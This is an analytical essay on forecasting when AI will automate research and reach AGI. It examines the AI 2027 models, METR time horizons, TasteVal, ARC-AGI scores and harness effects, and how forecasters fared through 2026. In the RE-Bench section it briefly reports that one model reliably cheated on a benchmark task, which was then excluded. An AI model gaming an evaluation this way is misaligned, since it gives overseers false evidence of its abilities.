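The group's best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the calculations behind the first part of the scenario. They estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", which they defined as an agent that codes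 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't require the agents to be able to decide which experiments are worth running.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

RE-Bench is a set of seven realistic AI research tasks, such as making training code run faster. Each has a continuous score, so people and AI systems can keep improving their solutions. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

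On these tasks the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025, the best AI result was about 0.6, from a setup that made several attempts and kept the best. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person would average in eight hours. They fitted an S-curve to past record scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

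They said a system scoring 1.5 would still need close supervision on most real eight-hour tasks, but could sometimes work for hours with little help. It would have to close seven gaps to become a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes the ones before it, so the times add up. The table gives median estimates in months, at the pace of AI progress in 2024. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

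| Gap | What the system must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long coding projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
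| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Overcome obstacles that nobody has listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This is the clearest case of a pathway model helping to interpret a benchmark. By Lifland's estimates, a system that saturates RE-Bench is about three and a half years of ordinary progress away from a superhuman coder. By FutureSearch's, it is more than six years away. Someone who disagrees can say which row is wrong. The largest dispute is over feedback. AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so they might do much worse on work that nobody can score quickly. To estimate this gap, Jurkovic compared models' results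 on messy and tidy tasks, and found that the messy results lagged by 15 months for short tasks and seven months for long ones.

The sums understate the uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months. With the skewed distribution he used, the median is six months but the average is about 21, because a few very long delays raise it. The simulation also assumed that if one gap proved hard, the others probably would too.

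AI would shorten the wait by speeding up research along the way. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. He and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms and computing power each supplied half of AI progress, so the overall pace would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.75 times normal. If the pace rose exponentially from 1 to 4.75 as AI closed the gaps, 42.5 months of ordinary progress would take about 21 months. The full simulations gave median dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

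FutureSearch accepted the forecast for RE-Bench but thought a system that saturated it might be very far from a superhuman coder. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* points out that even on a well-defined project, a team of agents must choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the more general objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job needs, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously remote from real work, but concedes that this history is a reason for caution. The "other" row allows for such surprises, but its size is a guess, and it is hard to correct because no existing benchmark could show when AI has reached the later milestones.

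### Extending the time horizon

The second method starts from METR's 80% time horizon instead of a list of gaps. That horizon was 15 minutes for the best AI in March 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 1.5 months. Lifland's was ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR compares AI with competent newcomers instead of the best engineers. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

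They also disagreed with themselves about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. The second possibility changes the forecast completely. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

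The table shows how long after March 2025 AI would reach various horizons, before adjusting for cost, speed or faster research.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 45 months |

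Critics in 2025 focused on this curve, which reaches an infinite horizon by December 2028 however well current systems perform. If the best AI in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, the curve would still have reached a ten-year horizon less than four months later than in the table. The forecast hardly depends on its starting point, so it makes little use of the benchmark.

Lifland answered that the starting point and the shape are connected, so anyone who assumes a much lower horizon should also think an accelerating curve less likely at that level. He expects acceleration because a one-month project already requires most of the skills needed for a two-month project, whereas a two-day task may require many skills that a one-day task does not. Even an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length could have a finite horizon, because METR measures absolute success and people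 themselves fail more often on longer tasks.

In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods and credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. He let the chance of acceleration rise as horizons grew instead of fixing it at the start, which added five months to the time-horizon method's median.

A correction for diminishing returns mattered more, adding 13 months to the time-horizon forecast and eight to the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast. In the original model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the revised model, each doubling of cumulative research yields the same amount of progress. If cumulative research would have doubled every two years anyway, permanently doubling research effort eventually puts a company two years ahead, but no further. Together with the other changes, this correction moved the median forecast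 for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 by the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 by benchmarks-and-gaps.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the whole route in one simulation. Its inputs are the computing power available for training and for experiments, the number of human researchers, and the work that AI can take over from them. It also tracks research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The milestones are as follows:

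| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Without human coders, it gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | It can also replace the researchers, with research taste equal to that of the best one |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | It is further above the best researcher, by twice the distance between the best and the median |
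| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | It is further above the best humans, by twice the distance between them and the median professional |

The Automated Coder resembles Cotra's adequacy and parity milestones, but for coding alone. Unlike the superhuman coder of the earlier forecast, it doesn't have to be dozens of times faster or more numerous than the people it replaces. The group avoids the term AGI in its definitions, but in 2026 it used Top-Expert-Dominating AI as its version of AGI when comparing its forecasts over time. That endpoint is the least developed part of the simulation, which is mainly about AI research and converts research skill into general ability in a way the group describes as very rough.

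The model uses the benchmark only in its first stage, where it converts METR's time-horizon trend into a relation between time horizon and effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). A forecaster chooses the horizon that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and the simulation calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach that horizon. After that, the speed of progress depends mostly on research taste and the computing power available for experiments.

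At its median settings, the new model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031. The original time-horizon method gave much earlier dates: January 2027 if horizon growth accelerates and September 2028 if it stays steady. About two years of the five-year difference from the January 2027 date came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Part of the old estimate was due to a programming error. Revised parameters, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

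These corrections had changed the group's views more than new evidence had. In December 2025 Lifland moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model, and later corrections to that model justified it.

### How far research can speed itself up

Once AI does all the research, better software makes AI a better researcher, who improves the software further. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on two numbers. Let S be software efficiency. As S rises, ideas become harder to find, and each further improvement requires more research effort, at a rate given by β. AI's research taste also improves as S rises, at a rate given by m. If taste is the only thing that improves, the growth rate of software is

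growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

When m is greater than β, growth speeds up. When it is smaller, growth slows down. The AI Futures Project expresses the same condition as the ratio between the time taken by one doubling of research speed and the time taken by the next:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Its median values are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which give b ≈ 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. The *AI 2027* forecast had implied a b of about 0.7. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings would take about 17 months if b is 0.7, 30 months if it is 1, and 45 months if it is 1.2. If b is 0.7, infinitely many doublings would take only 20 months, although physical limits would take effect before then.

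The group calls it a "taste-only singularity" when b is below 1. This occurred in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, and 17% were at least as fast as *AI 2027*. Progress can still be rapid when b is above 1, because companies would also be buying more chips.

Experiments are the main limit. A company with a million automated coders may write code very quickly and then wait for chips to test it on. Adding coders also helps less than speeding them up. In the simulation, having 100 times as many coders helps about as much as making them 10 times faster. Further coding automation therefore matters less and less, while better taste keeps helping because it makes each experiment more valuable. In August 2026 the group added another limit that it had overlooked. A company must train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

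### The revisions of 2026

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) showed that the forecast date for the Automated Coder still depended heavily on the assumed shape of the time-horizon curve. Changing the parameter that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give narrower ranges. Kokotajlo had already tried a constant doubling time in December 2025, which delayed his date by five years, to 2034. He suspected that the faster trend since 2024 came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain, rather than from an inherently accelerating curve.

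*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued the fast trend, so he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. It may be right, but changing the measurement model in response to an impression of a new system makes the benchmark a less independent check on the forecast.

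In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to locate that milestone, and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. In the simplest version, the time remaining is

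doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. The current uplift is very uncertain. With a value of 1.04, which he treated as something like a lower bound after a METR study, the wait would be about 44 months. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in April and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would be nine months. Employees may well exaggerate the benefit, and METR thought the volunteers in its own study were biased in the other direction.

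The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the parameters for each method himself, and the group acknowledges that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced such choices.

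### The scenario against events

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress on each quantity with the progress in their own scenario. A pace of 1 means that actual progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13.

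Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category and got figures from 58% to 66%, which they summarised as 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, but they thought these figures less informative. In July they revised the overall estimate to about 75% as more data arrived. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, but it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included SWE-bench Verified, so part of the increase may come from that change.

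Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's originally published graph, because the graph contained an error. A reader who judged the forecast by the graph would conclude that AI was well behind schedule, although the model was almost exactly right on this measure. The estimated speed-up of AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

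If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation assumes that the same ratio holds for the whole route, but the grading covers only the part before automated research, where progress still depends mainly on people and chips. A scenario could therefore be accurate about 2025 and badly wrong about what happens after AI takes over the research.

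Other forecasters made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 81%. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the public, experienced forecasters and AI experts all underestimated overall AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

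The latest forecasts are much earlier. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new date depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, so if AI's share was still 80%, AI alone could have sped up progress by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to more than 2.

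### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Even after AI automates coding, the route depends on research taste, and until recently forecasters had to guess how fast AI's research taste was improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill. It gave AI systems eight unpublished research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of one H100, a powerful AI chip, with an overall limit of 120 hours.

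Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The main measure is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the AI needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the AI needs 20, the AI is twice as efficient.

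The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's final score, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends come from the same attempts and probably differ because scores rise quickly at first and then flatten, so a system that finds a good approach early saves a lot of computing time even if it finishes only slightly ahead. The three-month figure is more useful for estimating how fast a company can get through familiar research than how much better its eventual discoveries will be.

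Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' official solutions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. They found no new components in about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts either. But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard, since 92% of their solutions adjusted or combined known methods and the rest modified one. The test therefore shows that current models can match good researchers at this kind of work, but it can't show whether either group would have a new idea when one was necessary.

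TasteVal is easier than research at a leading company because its problems are small, an experiment's score usually comes back within minutes, and researchers can see whether they are making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

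In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August parameters, taste doubled about every eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, it doubled every 4.6 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their figure, the model's estimated chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the recent trend continues, that large-scale research follows the same trend as small problems, and that the unmeasured parts of taste improve just as quickly.

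The most important unmeasured part is deciding which problems are worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE tests a related skill by having models choose one proposal from each of many pairs of AI safety research proposals. The correct answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with it only 77% of the time. A model that matched human preferences perfectly might still choose the less fruitful project. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared more than 90,000 AI-generated proposals, based on research available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This result is a reason for caution about extending the TasteVal trend to all of research judgement, although the test would also give a low score to a proposal that was better than anything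 people went on to publish.

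## Reading one trend under rival pathways

A forecaster who isn't sure which route leads to AGI can keep several pathways in mind and let each new result change how much she believes in each. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two pathways A and B,

P(A | result) / P(B | result) = P(A) / P(B) × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two pathways. If those probabilities are equal, the odds stay the same, however impressive the result is.

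Suppose she gives a 50% chance that current methods are enough for AGI, 30% that one component is missing, such as lasting memory, and 20% that AGI needs a new paradigm. She then sees either a new model improve on a wide range of benchmarks or a model built with current methods pass a test of the disputed component, for example by getting steadily better at a job over several months. The figures in the table are illustrative.

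| Pathway | Prior | Chance of a broad gain | After a broad gain | Chance of passing the targeted test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 50% | 80% | 61% | 70% | 83% | 26% |
| One component is missing | 30% | 60% | 27% | 20% | 14% | 41% |
| AGI needs a new paradigm | 20% | 40% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 33% |

She gets the 61% by multiplying each pathway's prior by the chance of a broad gain under that pathway, which gives 0.40, 0.18 and 0.08, and then dividing 0.40 by the total of 0.66. The odds of current methods against a new paradigm start at 2.5 to 1, rise to 5 to 1 after the broad gain, and reach 35 to 1 after a pass on the targeted test. The pass is a diagnostic result, meaning it is much more probable under one pathway than under another.

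Broad gains are also easy to double-count. If she treated gains on three benchmarks as independent, her confidence in current methods would rise to 77%. But one training run may have produced all three, and Ho and colleagues found that a single number per model explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. Three gains from one release therefore deserve little more weight than a single gain.

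### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series is a good practice case because its designers explained beforehand what each test was for. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It therefore tries to test how quickly a system works out something unfamiliar, using tasks that require no language or specialist knowledge.

| Test | Task | Early score | Later score |
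|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, in about 30 seconds for a person | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same with several interacting rules, in about five minutes | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 70.3% on the standard harness, 100% with an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

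Chollet called o3's result on the first test a "step-function increase" in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2024). Chollet and colleagues later reported that o3 scored 3% on the second test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest November scores. The 70.3% figure is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 makes progress look more abrupt than it is. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score for a completed level is

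(actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the baseline to save money. On a level that the AI can already finish, a fivefold gain in efficiency can therefore raise its score from 4% to 100%.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels. But OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

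### The effect of the harness

At launch, ARC Prize decided to base its official scores on one plain setup without tools, because it believed an AGI shouldn't need help designed for a particular task. It also had evidence that such help didn't carry over to other tasks. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this scandalous for an otherwise capable model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) soon offered an explanation. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew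 too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's report, "OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5", compares this 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two models ran under different settings. Chollet saw a "potential parity issue" in such comparisons but thought them acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

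GPT-6 Astra's results in September showed how much the settings mattered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores, this time on unpublished games. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With OpenAI's settings, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and every run cost less. Astra could evidently understand nearly all the games, but it often failed to choose the right notes to carry forward.

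The gap is therefore largely evidence about memory within one short game, not over months of work. It has persisted in newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with its own settings, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and 97.7%.

### What each pathway predicted

Nobody who wrote about these pathways gave a probability for ARC-AGI-3, but their earlier statements show roughly what they should have expected.

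If current methods are enough, scores should have risen quickly at several companies. Sarma and colleagues had already listed robust performance on unfamiliar reasoning tasks as evidence for this view. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% within eight months of the launch.

If one component is missing, scores should have stayed low until developers supplied it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written before the launch, said the new test would require "exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition, and alignment". The harness effect partly fits this prediction, since better retention raised scores substantially, but Astra achieved most of the improvement without it.

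The launch paper contains the clearest prediction of a barrier. It argued that reasoning models remained tied to the knowledge in their training data and to fields where a computer can check the answer, and that they coped poorly with anything really new. ARC Prize says it also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games that it solved, and reported that this expectation was wrong. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

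Supporters of a new paradigm could answer that Astra may contain one, since OpenAI has published little about how it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too vague to settle the question. However, a secret breakthrough at one company wouldn't explain why two competitors caught up within ten weeks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The model used short sequences of moves to test guesses about a game, and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any one component.

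A better answer is that the test is narrow. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Even so, the test was meant to measure learning from little experience, one of the main abilities that supporters of a new paradigm think AI lacks. It was not meant to measure memory over months of work. Reasonable probabilities for the result might therefore be 0.5 if current methods are enough, 0.45 if lasting memory is missing, and 0.1 if AGI needs a new paradigm. With the original priors, these give posteriors of 62%, 33% and 5%. The result is strong evidence against the new-paradigm pathway but barely changes the relative odds of the other two.

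Language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and then o3 reached 75.7% by reasoning at length before it answered. That jump supports the missing-component pathway only if the cutoff date for "current methods" falls before the first reasoning models.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the order of arrival

Pathways also differ in the order in which abilities would arrive. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

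Few people expected anything like this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of this class was about 2054. In the previous year's survey, the median for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. The medians come from different surveys and may not reflect any one person's views, but they suggest that many researchers expected AI to match people in general before solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

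Todd made a similar mistake. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and solving problems that need new insights. There was almost no gap, as AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and produced its proof about the equations of fluid flow in the same month, September 2026.

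AI is still weak at some things most competent employees can do, such as the everyday work Hong tested and tasks that require judgement. Nobody has announced a general model that keeps learning reliably for months.

Both views predict this order, so it is weaker evidence for either than it looks. The ARC-AGI-3 launch paper, though sceptical, argued that existing models could automate any field in which they had enough knowledge and an exact check on their answers. Mathematics in Lean is an ideal example. Someone who thinks current methods are enough would also expect checkable work to come first, with judgement to follow. Both camps were therefore surprised more by when the proof came than by where it came in the order.

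It is stronger evidence against the narrower claims that AI would find problems especially hard if they took people more than a few hours, and that long projects need lasting memory. The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines, yet files and a proof checker could replace much of that memory by storing each result and confirming that it was sound. This may not work without such a checker.

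The amount of human help also matters. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore stronger evidence that AI can follow a good direction than that it can choose one.

### Newman's indicators

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced o3, Steve Newman listed signs that would distinguish a fast route to AGI from a slow one. Few people have listed such signs in advance. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

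In his slow scenario, reasoning models keep improving on benchmarks, but only on self-contained tasks with clear answers. Agents mostly disappoint, AI research goes only about twice as fast, and by 2035 AI has changed the economy but not transformed it. In his fast scenario, AI-generated training data and AI-assisted research drive rapid progress, and researchers find several breakthroughs, probably including continual learning. Even then, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck.

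If AI followed the fast route, Newman expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The table lists seven of these indicators.

| Indicator | Expected on the fast route | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Sustained gains, perhaps with superhuman scores on tests such as FrontierMath | Met |
| Tasks without clear answers | Training methods extend to them | Partly met: models improved but still lag on judgement |
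| Work inside an organisation | AI finds what it needs in a company's own records | Partly met: agents do useful work but fall short of an employee |
| Long tasks | Agents stay coherent for hours, with months in prospect | Met for software |
| Adoption | AI spreads beyond enthusiasts | Partly met: use is growing, but effects on GDP and jobs are small |
| Investment | Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Met |
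| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | Unclear: no public sign of reliable continual learning |

AI progress has clearly been faster than in Newman's slow scenario. Agents can do long software projects, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic already roughly matches the twofold speed-up that the scenario allowed for the decade. But many of the fast scenario's indicators have not been met, mostly those for work without clear answers and for continual learning.

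Newman's fast scenario includes an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding but limited elsewhere. That is a fair description of late 2026, but it also resembles his slow scenario, in which AI never gets past such tasks. The current mix of strengths and weaknesses therefore can't show whether the weaknesses are temporary. Faster improvement on the weak indicators would show that they are, since only the fast scenario predicts it. Slow adoption would be less informative, because Newman thought regulation and entrenched interests could delay adoption without delaying AGI.

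### How the forecasters did

Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts with results helps separate mistakes about pathways from mistakes about speed. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. These were his two clear misses, both in fields where a computer can check the answer. His other three forecasts were within his ranges or on course to be.

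Most forecasters made the same error of expecting slower progress. They expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Experienced forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* came closer, though events have moved somewhat more slowly than it described. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

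Someone who assumed that high scores would quickly transform the economy would therefore have predicted the economic effects badly, even with perfect forecasts of the scores. The fast rise in scores shows that the sceptics, like nearly everyone else, underestimated the rate of progress on what benchmarks measure, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the remaining obstacles.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. These are errors about rates and measurement, and a forecaster can correct them without changing her view of which pathway is right.

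### Training towards the test

A high score is weak evidence if the developer trained the model on similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the right colours in its reasoning, even though the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour. A company can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train on millions of the solutions. Keeping a set of questions private does little to prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones.

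Scores can also rise without much general ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is almost 12 times o3's score in 2025, although o3 could do far more outside the test.

A forecaster can include this possibility in her probabilities. In the original example, a model had a 70%, 20% or 5% chance of passing the targeted test, depending on the pathway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on close imitations of the test, and that such training gives any model a 90% chance of passing. The three chances become 80%, 55% and 47.5%. After a pass, she would assign current methods a probability of 61% instead of 83%, no higher than she would after an ordinary broad gain.

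ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, so imitation should help less on them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. The result shows that a harness can raise scores a great deal without any change to the model, but it covers only the public games, and the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Astra's 99.9% on unpublished games is much better evidence of general ability, especially since AI made large advances in mathematics at about the same time.

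### Explaining results afterwards

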